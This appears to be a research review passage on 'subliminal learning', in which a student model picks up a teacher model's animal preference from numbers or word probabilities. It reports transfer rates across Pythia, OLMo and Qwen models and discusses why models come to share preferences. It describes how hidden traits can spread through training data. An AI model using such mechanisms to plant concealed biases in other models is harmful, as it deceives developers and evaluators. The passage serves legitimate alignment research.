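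Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how a student model can pick up a preference from numbers written by a teacher model. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction. This slightly alters the numbers it writes, and the student learns to reproduce them by shifting its own activations in nearly the same direction. In a copy of the same model, that direction also produces a preference for owls. In an unrelated model, it may have a different effect or none. Steering a model along its own direction for a trait reliably helped it predict numbers from a copy of itself with that trait. Steering OLMo along its own directions made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, but steering either of two versions of OLMo 3 made it better at predicting the other's.

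*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further, arguing that teacher and student must share their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this claim is too strong. They used small models that differed in known ways, and compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median rise in those runs.

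| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

If the biased numbers had made no difference, only a few per cent of runs would normally have beaten every control. Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting point, but sharing one made the effect much larger among the Pythia models. Transfer was more even in a second experiment, in which students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But those probabilities also cover animal names, and when Tang and colleagues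 left the names out of training in a related experiment, much less of the preference transferred.

In experiments with word probabilities that paired checkpoints of one model, a teacher from step 2,000 of pretraining could pass its preference to much later checkpoints, but later teachers passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000. When a preference fails to pass between two checkpoints, the student may not yet be able to acquire it, even though the teacher can pass it on.

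Other results suggest that developers can't assume the effect will occur, or that it won't. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. They report that it disappears when researchers train all the weights, though Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia after training all the weights. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Llama 3 students barely changed even though researchers could roughly recover the teacher's instruction from the same data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model became better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a version of itself that was good at the task. When a Nemotron model was the student instead, it scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control.

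A student model that says it loves owls may not share its teacher's preference in any deep sense. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher that loved wolves. When the opening instructions, a line about who made the model, matched those used in training, about 50 per cent of Qwen's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. Without any opening instructions, 13 per cent did, compared with 9 per cent before training. A shared goal should hold across contexts, but this preference mostly disappeared when that line was removed. These studies are much better evidence about how a tendency to give certain answers spreads than about whether two models want the same thing.

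### Why models agree, and what that says about the next one

Suppose all 23 models in a study favour the same outcome, and a researcher wants to know what models in general prefer. If the models have causes in common, they don't count as 23 separate pieces of evidence. A standard formula gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative about the average:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

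Here n is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between any two models' results. If ρ is 0.5, 23 models provide about as much evidence as two independent models. They may be more useful for predicting the next model's result, because a cause that the 23 models share may also affect the new one. Whether it does depends on what the cause is.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that similar preferences come from overlapping pretraining text. If they are right, another company's model should have the same preferences, provided it learns from much the same text and later training doesn't override them. The results from WildChat and Alpaca show that fine-tuning can override an opinion within a few hundred steps. Shared text is therefore a better basis for predicting the preferences of base models, and preferences that developers have no reason to train on, than for predicting opinions on immigration.

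Training on other models' outputs can make models agree even when they have no common ancestor. Llama and Qwen models both became more neutral after training on WildChat, whose answers came from GPT-3.5. This suggests that a new model trained on the same answers would also become more neutral, but the prediction may not hold once developers train on a different chatbot's answers. Companies don't always publish what they train on, so outsiders may mistake a widely copied habit for one that all language models develop independently.

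Shared training methods are a weaker basis for prediction when we don't know what data they were applied to. The same algorithm could push a model towards supporting immigration or opposing it, depending on which answers the researchers marked as better. We can predict more if we also know what kind of answer is rewarded. If developers all reward answers that people find helpful, we can expect their next models to give such answers in similar tasks, whatever their weights. We still wouldn't know from this whether the models want to help or want high ratings.

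Common ancestry is the best reason to expect a later checkpoint to resemble an earlier one, but it gives no reason to expect the same of an unrelated model. It is also easy to rely on too heavily, because related models can still differ. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed sharply within a single 40-step run, and one Llama base model acquired different opinions depending on which of two ordinary data sets it was trained on.

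Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing models that differ in only one of them. Bhatia and colleagues did this by training two model families on each of two data sets, and Tang and colleagues by varying starting weights and data order separately. Finished commercial models from different companies rarely allow such comparisons, because they usually differ in text, methods, teachers and ancestry all at once. An evaluator who knows none of these things about a new model can use agreement among older models to choose which goals to test for first, but still has to run the tests.
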